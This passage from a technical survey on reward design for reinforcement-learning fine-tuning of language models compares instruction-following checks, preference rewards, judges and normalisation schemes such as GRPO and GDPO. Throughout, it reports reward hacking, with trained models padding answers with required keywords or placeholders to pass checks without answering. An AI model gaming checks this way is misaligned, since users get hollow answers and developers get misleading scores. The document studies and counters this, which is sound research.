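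The main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO. Training on the checks alone raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores on school mathematics and general reasoning barely changed, and the score on a general knowledge test fell by about two points, so the decline was mostly in open-ended answers.

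One training prompt, for example, asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the required words in bold. If the output is long enough, it meets all the length, keyword and formatting conditions, but it never gives the correct price cut of 19.6 yuan.

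Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from the test prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well each response answered the remaining prompt. It rated the original model's responses higher than the trained model's. Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward. The best one-sentence summary of an article probably doesn't have words that start with successive letters of the alphabet, for example, but the flower-shop prompt leaves plenty of room for a proper answer.

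### Adding a preference reward

To counter this, the team added a score $S$ from an open preference reward model, but only for responses that had earned something from the checks:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The value 7 was chosen because it was close to the reward model's average score. The rule is a form of gating, because a response's preference score counts only when its $V$ is positive.

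Suppose a prompt has one constraint, with $V = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the policy writes three responses. The preference scores are invented, and the advantages come from GRPO's formula.

| Response | $V$ | $S$ | Mixed reward $F$ | Advantage, checks only | Advantage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good answer, meets the constraint | 1 | 9 | 2 | +0.71 | +1.37 |
| B: repeated keywords, meets the constraint | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.71 | -0.39 |
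| C: good answer, misses the constraint | 0 | 9 | 0 | -1.41 | -0.98 |

With the checks alone, GRPO can't distinguish A from B and makes both more likely. With the mixed reward it makes B less likely, but only because the group contains A. If the group had contained only B and C, B would still have had the higher reward, and the update would have made its repeated keywords more likely. C's high preference score adds nothing to its reward. This avoids the problem with adding the rewards together for code, where the preference reward alone can determine which of several failing programs scores highest.

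The formula is harder to justify when a prompt has several constraints. If the weights make $V$ the share of constraints met, a well-written response that meets one of five gets 1.2, while a poorly written one that meets all five gets 0.5. A poorly written response that meets one constraint gets -0.3, which is less than a response that meets none would get. If each constraint is worth a full point instead, the same three responses get 2, 4.5 and 0.5, which is a more sensible order for a reward meant to teach compliance.

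The mixed run scored 86.1% on IFEval, 30% on IFBench and 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2. It therefore avoided most of the loss in chat quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. That quarter is 4.5 points on 300 prompts, which could be chance. The released version of Tülu 3, which had a more general stage of RLVR after DPO, scored 82.4%, 28.9% and 34.5%, so the mixed run was clearly ahead of it only on IFEval.

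The preference reward may not have caused all of the lost compliance, because the runs also differed in other ways. The mixed run took 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, whereas the standard set-up ran for around 2,000 steps with 16. In another of the paper's experiments, training the same starting model on the checks alone, but with a different set of prompts, reached 89.7% on IFEval and only 30.6% on IFBench. A fair test would change only the reward.

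### Asking a judge about intent

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IFDecorator* that adding a preference reward trades instruction following against general performance without removing the cause of the reward hacking. In their example, a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a response that contains only the placeholder word "title" in brackets matches the required pattern. To prevent this, they add an intent check, in which a language model reads the instruction and judges whether the response does what the user wanted. The reward is 1 if the response passes this check and all the others, and 0 otherwise.

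The team measured shortcuts with *trip wires*, which are prompts that encourage them. Simple rules then detected copied placeholders, dummy list entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The trip wires never affected the reward, because a policy trained on them could have learned to avoid the listed patterns and find other shortcuts.

With the intent check, the model took shortcuts on 7.6% of trip-wire prompts, down from 14.5%. When the team trained with scripts alone, that share peaked at 66%, and a KL penalty did not solve the problem. A judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion still reduced shortcuts considerably. The full method raised Qwen2.5-32B's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.4% and left its average on 12 general benchmarks unchanged at 75.3%.

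These results don't show that the intent check is better than a preference reward, because Guo and colleagues did not train a model with the mixed reward for comparison. They also selected training prompts that were neither too easy nor impossible, which improved the results on its own. The intent check also involves a trade-off in measured scores, since training without it produced a higher IFEval score, 90.0%, but many more shortcuts. Losing points that came from placeholders may not matter, but that could also be true of some of the points lost with the mixed reward.

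### Averaging code checks and a judge's verdict

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) appeared shortly before the mixed reward. It criticises code-only checks rather than preference rewards, because code can't check, for example, whether a response has an encouraging tone. The method uses code to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to judge everything else. The code and the model each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average.

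Averaging the two scores is more lenient than requiring a response to pass both checks. A list of keywords that passes the code checks but fails the judge gets 0.5, whereas it would get 0 under the intent check's rule. The judge's task is also narrower, because it assesses only whether the response meets the stated constraints, not whether it serves the request as a whole.

The method raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 68.4% to 84.5%. Without the judge, the score reached only 74.7%, perhaps because code couldn't check more than three quarters of the constraints in the training data. Using the judge for every constraint, including word counts, gave 81.7%.

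The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas the score of Pyatkin's model fell. But the model that improved had received only supervised training, so it had no preference training to undo, and it started from a low score. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. The method seems to do little harm to chat quality, though it is hard to say whether it would protect a model that had already learned to chat well.

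The judge used eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts. This judge needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

The improvement did not carry over well to new constraints. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the main model on IFBench, where it scored 23.5%, compared with 22.1% for the model it started from. Their own method uses preference training for constraints such as tone, then reinforcement learning on code checks. Starting from the same model, it reached 90.4% on IFEval and 50.3% on IFBench in a single run. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10. But this order of training can't be a complete remedy, because Pyatkin's model had also gone through preference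 training before the checks damaged its answers.

### Calibrating the reward by likelihood

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) object to preference rewards and judges because either one needs an extra model in memory to score every response. Their method, CALIF, instead uses the reference model that the trainer has already loaded for the KL penalty.

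They start from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request without its constraints and $c$ the constraints. Then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y),$$

up to a divisor that is the same for every response. The second factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and a verifier stands in for it. The first is the probability of giving that response to the request alone, which a reward based only on checks leaves out. CALIF estimates it with the reference model's average log-probability per token:

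$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In one example, a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. A small Qwen3 model trained on checks alone wrote one sentence about speeds near that of light, followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji." This response had an $\ell$ of -5.05, or a typical token probability of 0.6%. The untrained model's fuller explanation had an $\ell$ of -1.25, or about 29% per token.

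Simply rewarding a higher likelihood didn't work. The model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 tokens to 1,677, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. CALIF therefore sets a range. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one without them. Their scores, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, are the lower and upper bounds, and if $V$ is the share of constraints met, the reward is

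$$R = \begin{cases} V & \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[V > 0] & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the bounds are -1.6 and -0.9 and three responses all meet the constraints. An evasive one at -5 gets 1.0, a proper answer at -1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at -0.3 gets 0. The bonus is only 0.1, but GRPO's normalisation gives it full weight when the responses differ only in whether they earned it. The upper bound also gives zero to a good answer that happens to be more predictable than the one sampled for comparison. Widening or narrowing the range, using estimates from eight samples, produced similar results, so the exact position of the bounds seems to matter little.

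The table gives averages over five set-ups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request.

| Training | IFBench, constraints met | Answer quality, 1-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checks alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept answer quality at its original level and preserved a little over 40% of the gain in compliance. Training with checks alone lowered the model's rating by 1.26 points even on prompts it passed both before and after training, so the drop in quality did not come only from meeting harder constraints. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised compliance only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

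Yoon and colleagues also gave the same 0.1 bonus to responses that a language-model judge rated above its average. CALIF did better on most measures of instruction following, but the judge's bonus produced better answers in three of four comparisons. This comparison did not test Pyatkin's mixed reward, which used a preference reward model and a gap of 1.5 points between good and bad answers. On the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, CALIF scored 29.8% on IFBench, close to the mixed run's 30%. The evidence that CALIF saves computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gives better results than a preference reward.

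### Responses the policy no longer tries

A verifier can also narrow the range of responses a policy produces, which may make later training harder. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on instruction checks and on mathematics, separately and in sequence. They sampled up to 32 responses per prompt to see which problems the models could still solve at least once.

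Training on instruction checks made "Answer" the most likely first word of the models' mathematics answers, which had often begun with step-by-step working. The models also solved fewer competition problems across repeated attempts. Forcing a trained model to open with step-by-step working let it solve some of these problems again, so it still had some of the ability.

The team then switched one of these models to mathematics training. GRPO gets a signal only from prompts that have both correct and wrong responses, and the share of these prompts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. By then the model got nearly half of the problems right every time and about half wrong every time.

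Mathematics training also narrowed the range of instructions a model could follow. It raised one model's average success rate on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. When mathematics training came first and instruction training second, a strong KL penalty preserved most of the mathematics performance but gave the smallest gains in instruction following. Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the runs included a preference reward. Wei and colleagues tried a short round of supervised training on step-by-step answers before training with the instruction checks. This delayed the shift to direct answers, but after 100 steps every response to the competition problems opened with one.

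## Combining several scores for one response

PPO and GRPO both use a single number as a response's score when they update the policy, so a developer who has a preference reward, a test result and a toxicity estimate must combine them. The formula determines which failures a high score on another measure can offset. The training algorithm then rescales the combined score, which can undo part of the formula's effect.

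### Weighted sums

The simplest formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

In a weighted sum, each weight sets how much a point on one score counts relative to points on the others. A developer can pick the weights by hand or fit them to ranked examples, as Mu and colleagues did for safety rules. Either way, the weights stay the same however low a score falls, so a very high score on one measure can offset a failure on another.

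*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two preference reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. A response is good on a measure if raters would prefer it to some reference response. Response A has a 90% chance of being good on each measure. Response B has a 45% chance of being good on harmlessness and a 99% chance on helpfulness. Adding the log-odds gives both responses the same score of about 4.4 (2.20 + 2.20 for A and -0.20 + 4.60 for B). But if the two judgements are independent, A has an 81% chance of being good on both measures and B has only a 45% chance.

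Doubling the weight on harmlessness puts A ahead, but a response with B's harmlessness would still tie with A if its chance of being good on helpfulness were about 99.9%.

### Gates

A gate pays one reward only if another has reached a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k & r_l \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the trainer adds the helpfulness score only when the harmlessness score is at least 0. A still gets 4.39, and B drops to -0.20. But above that threshold the reward is still an ordinary sum, so a response C with a 51% chance on harmlessness and 99% on helpfulness gets 0.04 + 4.60 = 4.64, more than A.

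A gate can also favour the wrong response when the gated score can be negative, as preference rewards often are. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing its tests, and only passing programs receive their preference score. A passing program with a preference score of -1.5 gets -0.5 in total, while a failing one gets 0, so the update favours the failing one. Shifting the preference score so that it's never negative fixes this. The threshold reward for word counts and formats has a similar flaw.

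The position of the threshold can matter a lot. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images and gave a reward for good language only if the caption was between 0.5 and 2 times as long as a reference caption. This gate gave a better balance than a linear length penalty and scored -19.0 instead of -33.0 on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs. When the team raised the upper limit from 2 to 3, captions grew from 203 to 313 tokens and the CapArena score fell to -62.7. With a limit of 6 the score was -36.7, so it didn't fall steadily as the limit rose.

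### A limit on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) changes the weight during training. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They also ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher on helpfulness and the refusal on harmlessness.

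The team trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$ on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, so a positive cost means that a response is probably unsafe. This gives the cost a meaningful zero, which an ordinary preference reward lacks. The goal is then

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

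where a larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. To solve this, the trainer introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] + d\big)\Big].$$

At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum, $r - \lambda c$. Between updates, $\lambda$ rises if the average cost is too high and falls once the constraint holds. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies a similar procedure to models that also take images, gives the update as

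$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the estimated amount by which the constraint is violated and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J_k = 0.5$. A multiplier of 5 rises to 6.42 in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1005. If a long safe period has driven $\lambda$ close to zero, the penalty may therefore take many steps to recover when the policy starts to misbehave.

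Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way in three rounds. Human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful than before, and the team reports that the method balanced the two goals better than fixed weights did.

The method limits only the average cost across responses. The team would have preferred to require every response to be safe, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that. If nine responses have a cost of -1 and the tenth has a cost of +8, the average is -0.1, which satisfies the constraint when $d = 0$. Later methods use stricter conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier.

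Constraints may suit rule-based rewards better than they suit learned costs. If the cost is 1 for a formatting error and 0 otherwise, its average is the error rate, and very safe responses can't offset a bad one. A developer can then limit errors to 2% of responses, which is easier than deciding how many points to subtract from the preference reward for each error.

### Reshaping scores before adding them

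Wang and colleagues keep the sum but change what goes into it. They start from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. Suppose the developer wants the policy to write what the reference model would write, restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy multiplies each reference probability by the chance that the response is good. With $\beta = 1$ the two formulas agree if $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. (Other values of $\beta$ make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.)

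If a good response is one that raters prefer to a reference response with score $r^{\text{ref}}$, the Bradley-Terry model supplies the chance, and the reward is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the total is therefore the log-probability that the response is good on every measure. The table shows this calculation for the three responses above.

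| Response | Good on harmlessness | Good on helpfulness | Plain sum | Gate | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 4.39 | -0.21 |
| B | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | -0.20 | -0.81 |
| C | 51% | 99% | 4.64 | 4.64 | -0.68 |

Only the transformed sum ranks A first and gives B and C nearly equal scores. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy under this sum is 1.8 times as likely to write A as B, if the two are equally likely under the reference model.

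The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the response's probability by about 10 under the raw score and by 1.01 under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't distinguish reliably between two such responses, so using the raw score changes the response's probability a lot based on weak evidence.

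For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of scores from 64 sampled responses per prompt. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using two reward models of 220 million parameters each. A separate evaluator model judged whether the trained policy had improved on both measures. The transformed sum did substantially better than the plain sum at every level of KL divergence, and the plain sum usually fell short on one of the two measures.

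To use a test result in this formula, the developer must first assign it a probability. If a passing program is right 95% of the time and a failing one 5% of the time, a pass contributes -0.05 and a failure -3.0. If the developer trusts the tests completely, a failure contributes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and no preference score can offset it.

GRPO's normalisation can undo the flattening at the top when every response in a group is already good.

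### Ranking within the verifier's groups

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes HERO, a method that combines a verifier with a learned reward model and gives the verifier priority. The verifier first separates right answers from wrong ones. The trainer then rescales the reward model's scores within each group, so that they rank the responses in that group without placing a wrong answer above a right one.

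Suppose a reward model gives 3 and -1 to two right answers and 4 and 0 to two wrong ones. Adding 1 for correctness raises the right answers to 4 and 0, so each ties with a wrong one. If HERO instead mapped the wrong answers to a range of 0 to 0.1 and the right ones to 0.9 to 1 (made-up ranges), the rewards would be 1.0 and 0.9 for the right answers and 0.1 and 0 for the wrong ones.

HERO also provides a signal when the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, which a verifier alone can't do. This seems useful when the answers are right, because the reward model can favour the clearer ones, but when they are wrong it carries the same risk as adding a preference reward when every program in a group fails its tests. HERO also adjusts the strength of training to the prompt's difficulty.

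### Why GRPO can't distinguish some totals

The remaining problem is scale. Suppose the policy writes two responses, and two rewards are each worth 0 or 1. In one case the second response wins on one reward and ties on the other, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another it wins on both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages, -0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The version in the earlier examples gives -1 and +1.)

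Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA designed GDPO to fix this. The trainer normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

It then normalises these sums across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Before this batch normalisation, a response that beats the other on one reward still gets +0.71 and the other gets -0.71, but if it wins on both rewards, the values are +1.41 and -1.41.

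A simpler option is to subtract the mean without dividing, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. This separates the two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. It is a partial fix, because the advantage still depends only on the total. The table shows four responses with different mixtures of successes.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
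| A | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | -1.50 | -0.75 | -1.37 |

GDPO gives A a larger advantage because fewer responses earned the first reward. This is useful if the first reward is for a correct answer, but less so if it is for a minor layout detail. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce and find that GDPO produces many more, but having more distinct values doesn't by itself make them better.

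One example in the GDPO paper is wrong. The paper says that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when the first reward is (1, 1, 0) across three responses and the second is (0, 0, 1). The normalised scores are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel, and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

### GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and code

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues used ToolRL's data and its two rewards, a format reward from 0 to 1 and a correctness reward from -3 to 3. The table shows results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in percent, averaged over five training runs.

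| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Without division by each group's standard deviation, the model never learned the format. The reason may have been the difference in scale, since rewards vary by at most 1 point in a group where responses differ only in format but can vary by 6 where they differ in correctness. The division gives both kinds of group similar weight, which keeps the correctness groups from dominating.

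In the mathematics experiment, each response received two rewards, each 1 or 0, for giving a correct answer and for using at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
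| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models still scored lower than before training. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in 4, and one was a tie. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is therefore too strong for accuracy. The claim is fair for length, since GDPO's responses went over the limit no more often than GRPO's in every comparison.

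Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on programming problems with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for length, which only fully correct programs could earn. GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed almost the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and broke the length limit less often. On CodeContests, for example, 2.5% of GDPO's programs had errors, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's.

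### An easy reward can outlast a lower weight

In the mathematics runs, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The 1.5B model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. To counter this, the team lowered the weight of the length reward on the 7B model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

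Part of the reason may be that GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight on length in groups where every answer is wrong, as it does with a linear length penalty.

A gate that let only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the 55.4% before training, and GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%. The gate also weakened the pressure to be brief, and 12.3% of GDPO's responses and 29.2% of GRPO's now went over the limit. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect.

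Which reward is easy to maximise depends on the task. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) found that a format reward in image classification reached its maximum early and diluted the accuracy reward. It also normalises each reward separately. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rewards alone and penalises large gradients instead. It reports that this keeps a model from focusing too much on format in mathematics.

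### Noise in a reward that barely varies

Dividing by a reward's own standard deviation can amplify noise when that standard deviation is small. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses. The first is clearly best on a reward the policy is still learning. On a reward it has already mastered, the scores differ only by noise, with the first response 0.05 below average and the second 0.05 above. GDPO scales this noise to -1.41 and +1.41, and the first response's real lead to +1.73. The first response then totals 0.32 and the second 0.84, so the update favours the wrong one. GRPO gets this case right, but it fails when the real difference is about as small as the noise.

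Rare failures have a similar effect on rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct ones is missing a formatting tag while every other response has the right format. GDPO gives that response -3.75 for format and +0.97 for correctness, a total of -2.78, which is lower than the -0.72 it gives a wrong answer in the right format. This is a harsh penalty for a missing tag, though it would be sensible if the rare failure were a dangerous response.

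SAW reduces the weight of rewards that have stopped varying much. It weights each reward in proportion to its *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. The table shows tool-calling accuracy, in percent, on a newer version of the leaderboard.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
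| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

The gains are small, and GDPO alone did worse than GRPO on the larger model. He et al. averaged four evaluations, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a method that compares the gradients of the rewards added about 160% to 190%.

The coefficient of variation suits a preference reward poorly because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the reward's weight almost to nothing. He et al. acknowledge that shifting a reward changes the result and suggest measuring scores from the lowest in the batch, but the weight would then depend on a single bad response. SAW would also give little weight to a safety reward that 98% of responses earn, even though the 2% that fail may matter most.

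### Rewards that measure the same thing

GDPO can also count one achievement twice. If two rewards always agree, the better of two responses gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. Rewards for code often overlap because a program that doesn't compile also can't run or pass its tests.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. GRPO therefore already divides by a larger number when rewards rise and fall together, but rewards with a wide range dominate that number. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation $\rho_{kl}$, which doesn't depend on range. If $R_i$ is the total reward,

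$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}}}.$$

The trainer leaves out rewards that don't vary within the group. With two responses that differ on one reward, the denominator is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. If one response scores higher on both rewards, the rewards are perfectly correlated, the denominator is 2, and the advantages are still ±0.5. CorrGRPO therefore removes the distinction between these cases that GDPO was designed to make, on the grounds that two rewards that agree may be measuring the same thing. But any two rewards that vary across only two responses are perfectly correlated, whether or not they measure the same thing, so estimating the correlation requires larger groups.

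CorrGRPO uses the same denominator for every response in a group, so it changes how strongly the group affects the update but not which of its responses score highest. Two copies of one reward can still outweigh a different reward. According to Hu and colleagues, another method, RDPO, removes the variation that the scores share before adding them, which addresses double counting more directly.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on code with seven rewards, including separate ones for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing every test. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

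| Qwen2.5-Coder | Before | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO did not meaningfully outperform GRPO on the three smaller models. Normalising seven overlapping rewards separately may count some of them repeatedly, which could explain this result, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on tool calls. The team then trained agents to finish tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results. A combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% under GRPO to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter one.

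### Which experiments used preference rewards

Most of the evidence on normalisation comes from runs without a reward model trained on people's preferences.

| Method | Scores combined | Learned preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness reward model, harm cost model | Yes, both |
| Transformed sum | Helpfulness and harmlessness reward models | Yes, both |
| HERO | Verifier, reward model | Yes, one |
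| GDPO | Rules and test results | No |
| CorrGRPO | Rules, test results, checks on agents' tasks | No |
| SAW | Rules for tool calls; a language-model judge for summaries | No |
| BalCapRL | Model judges of accuracy, coverage and language | No |

The captioning and summarisation experiments come closest to using preference rewards, because their judges give graded scores. Ye and colleagues found that separate normalisation was essential for captions. On DCScore, a measure of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 with separate normalisation and 38.0 when the trainer added the three rewards before normalising. For Reddit summaries, He and colleagues had a Gemini model score quality and conciseness out of 10 each. The total was 18.2 with GRPO, 18.8 with GDPO and 19.1 with GDPO plus SAW, but the same judge supplied the training reward and the evaluation.

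For a developer who wants to add tests to a preference reward, GDPO is useful because dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward model's arbitrary units, so the weight no longer depends on how widely its scores spread. But a reward model's scores almost never tie. Even when eight responses are about equally good, GDPO scales up the small differences between their preference scores to match the spread of large ones.

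Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests. GDPO gives a pass +1.62 and a failure -0.54. With equal weights, a failing program whose preference score is two standard deviations above the group's average gets a total of 1.46. A passing program one standard deviation below the average gets 0.62, so the update favours the failing program. With a weight of 0.25 on the preference reward, the totals are -0.04 and 1.37, and the passing program scores higher. But when all eight programs fail, lowering the weight doesn't change which one the update favours.

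## Assigning different rewards to different prompts and training stages

Adding scores together assumes that every scorer can grade every response. Often it can't. A request for advice about a difficult email has no test suite, and a mathematics problem with a known answer hardly needs a model of people's preferences. Developers can instead give each prompt its own scorer. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of prompts with checkable answers, $v$ the verifier's score and $r$ the preference reward, then

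$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & x \in \mathcal{V} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No response receives both scores, so an appealing explanation can't compensate for a wrong answer. But this formula doesn't reward a clear solution over a muddled one when both are correct, and nothing runs the code in a reply to a chat prompt. The developer has to hope that what the model learns from one kind of prompt carries over to the other. The two rewards still compete, because every update changes the same model. The balance between them depends on how many prompts each reward scores and how strongly each prompt affects the update.

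### Binary and continuous scores in one batch

Many PPO implementations standardise advantages across the whole batch. Suppose half of the responses answer mathematics problems, with advantages that have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the other half answer chat prompts, with a standard deviation of 3. If both groups average zero, standardising the batch changes their standard deviations to 0.19 and 1.40. The chat advantages are still spread 7.5 times as widely, so the chat responses have more influence on the update only because the reward model's scores vary more. The developer can prevent this by rescaling each kind of reward separately.

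GRPO automatically normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses. But if every response in a group gets the same score, the group provides no learning signal. Such ties are common with a pass-or-fail verifier and rare with a reward model. In a batch of 100 mathematics prompts and 100 chat prompts, if half of the mathematics prompts produce ties and no chat prompts do, chat supplies two thirds of the prompts that affect the update. If the policy later solves 80 of the mathematics problems every time, chat supplies at least five sixths, even though the developer hasn't changed the mix. DAPO avoids this drift by drawing extra problems and discarding those that the policy always or never solves.

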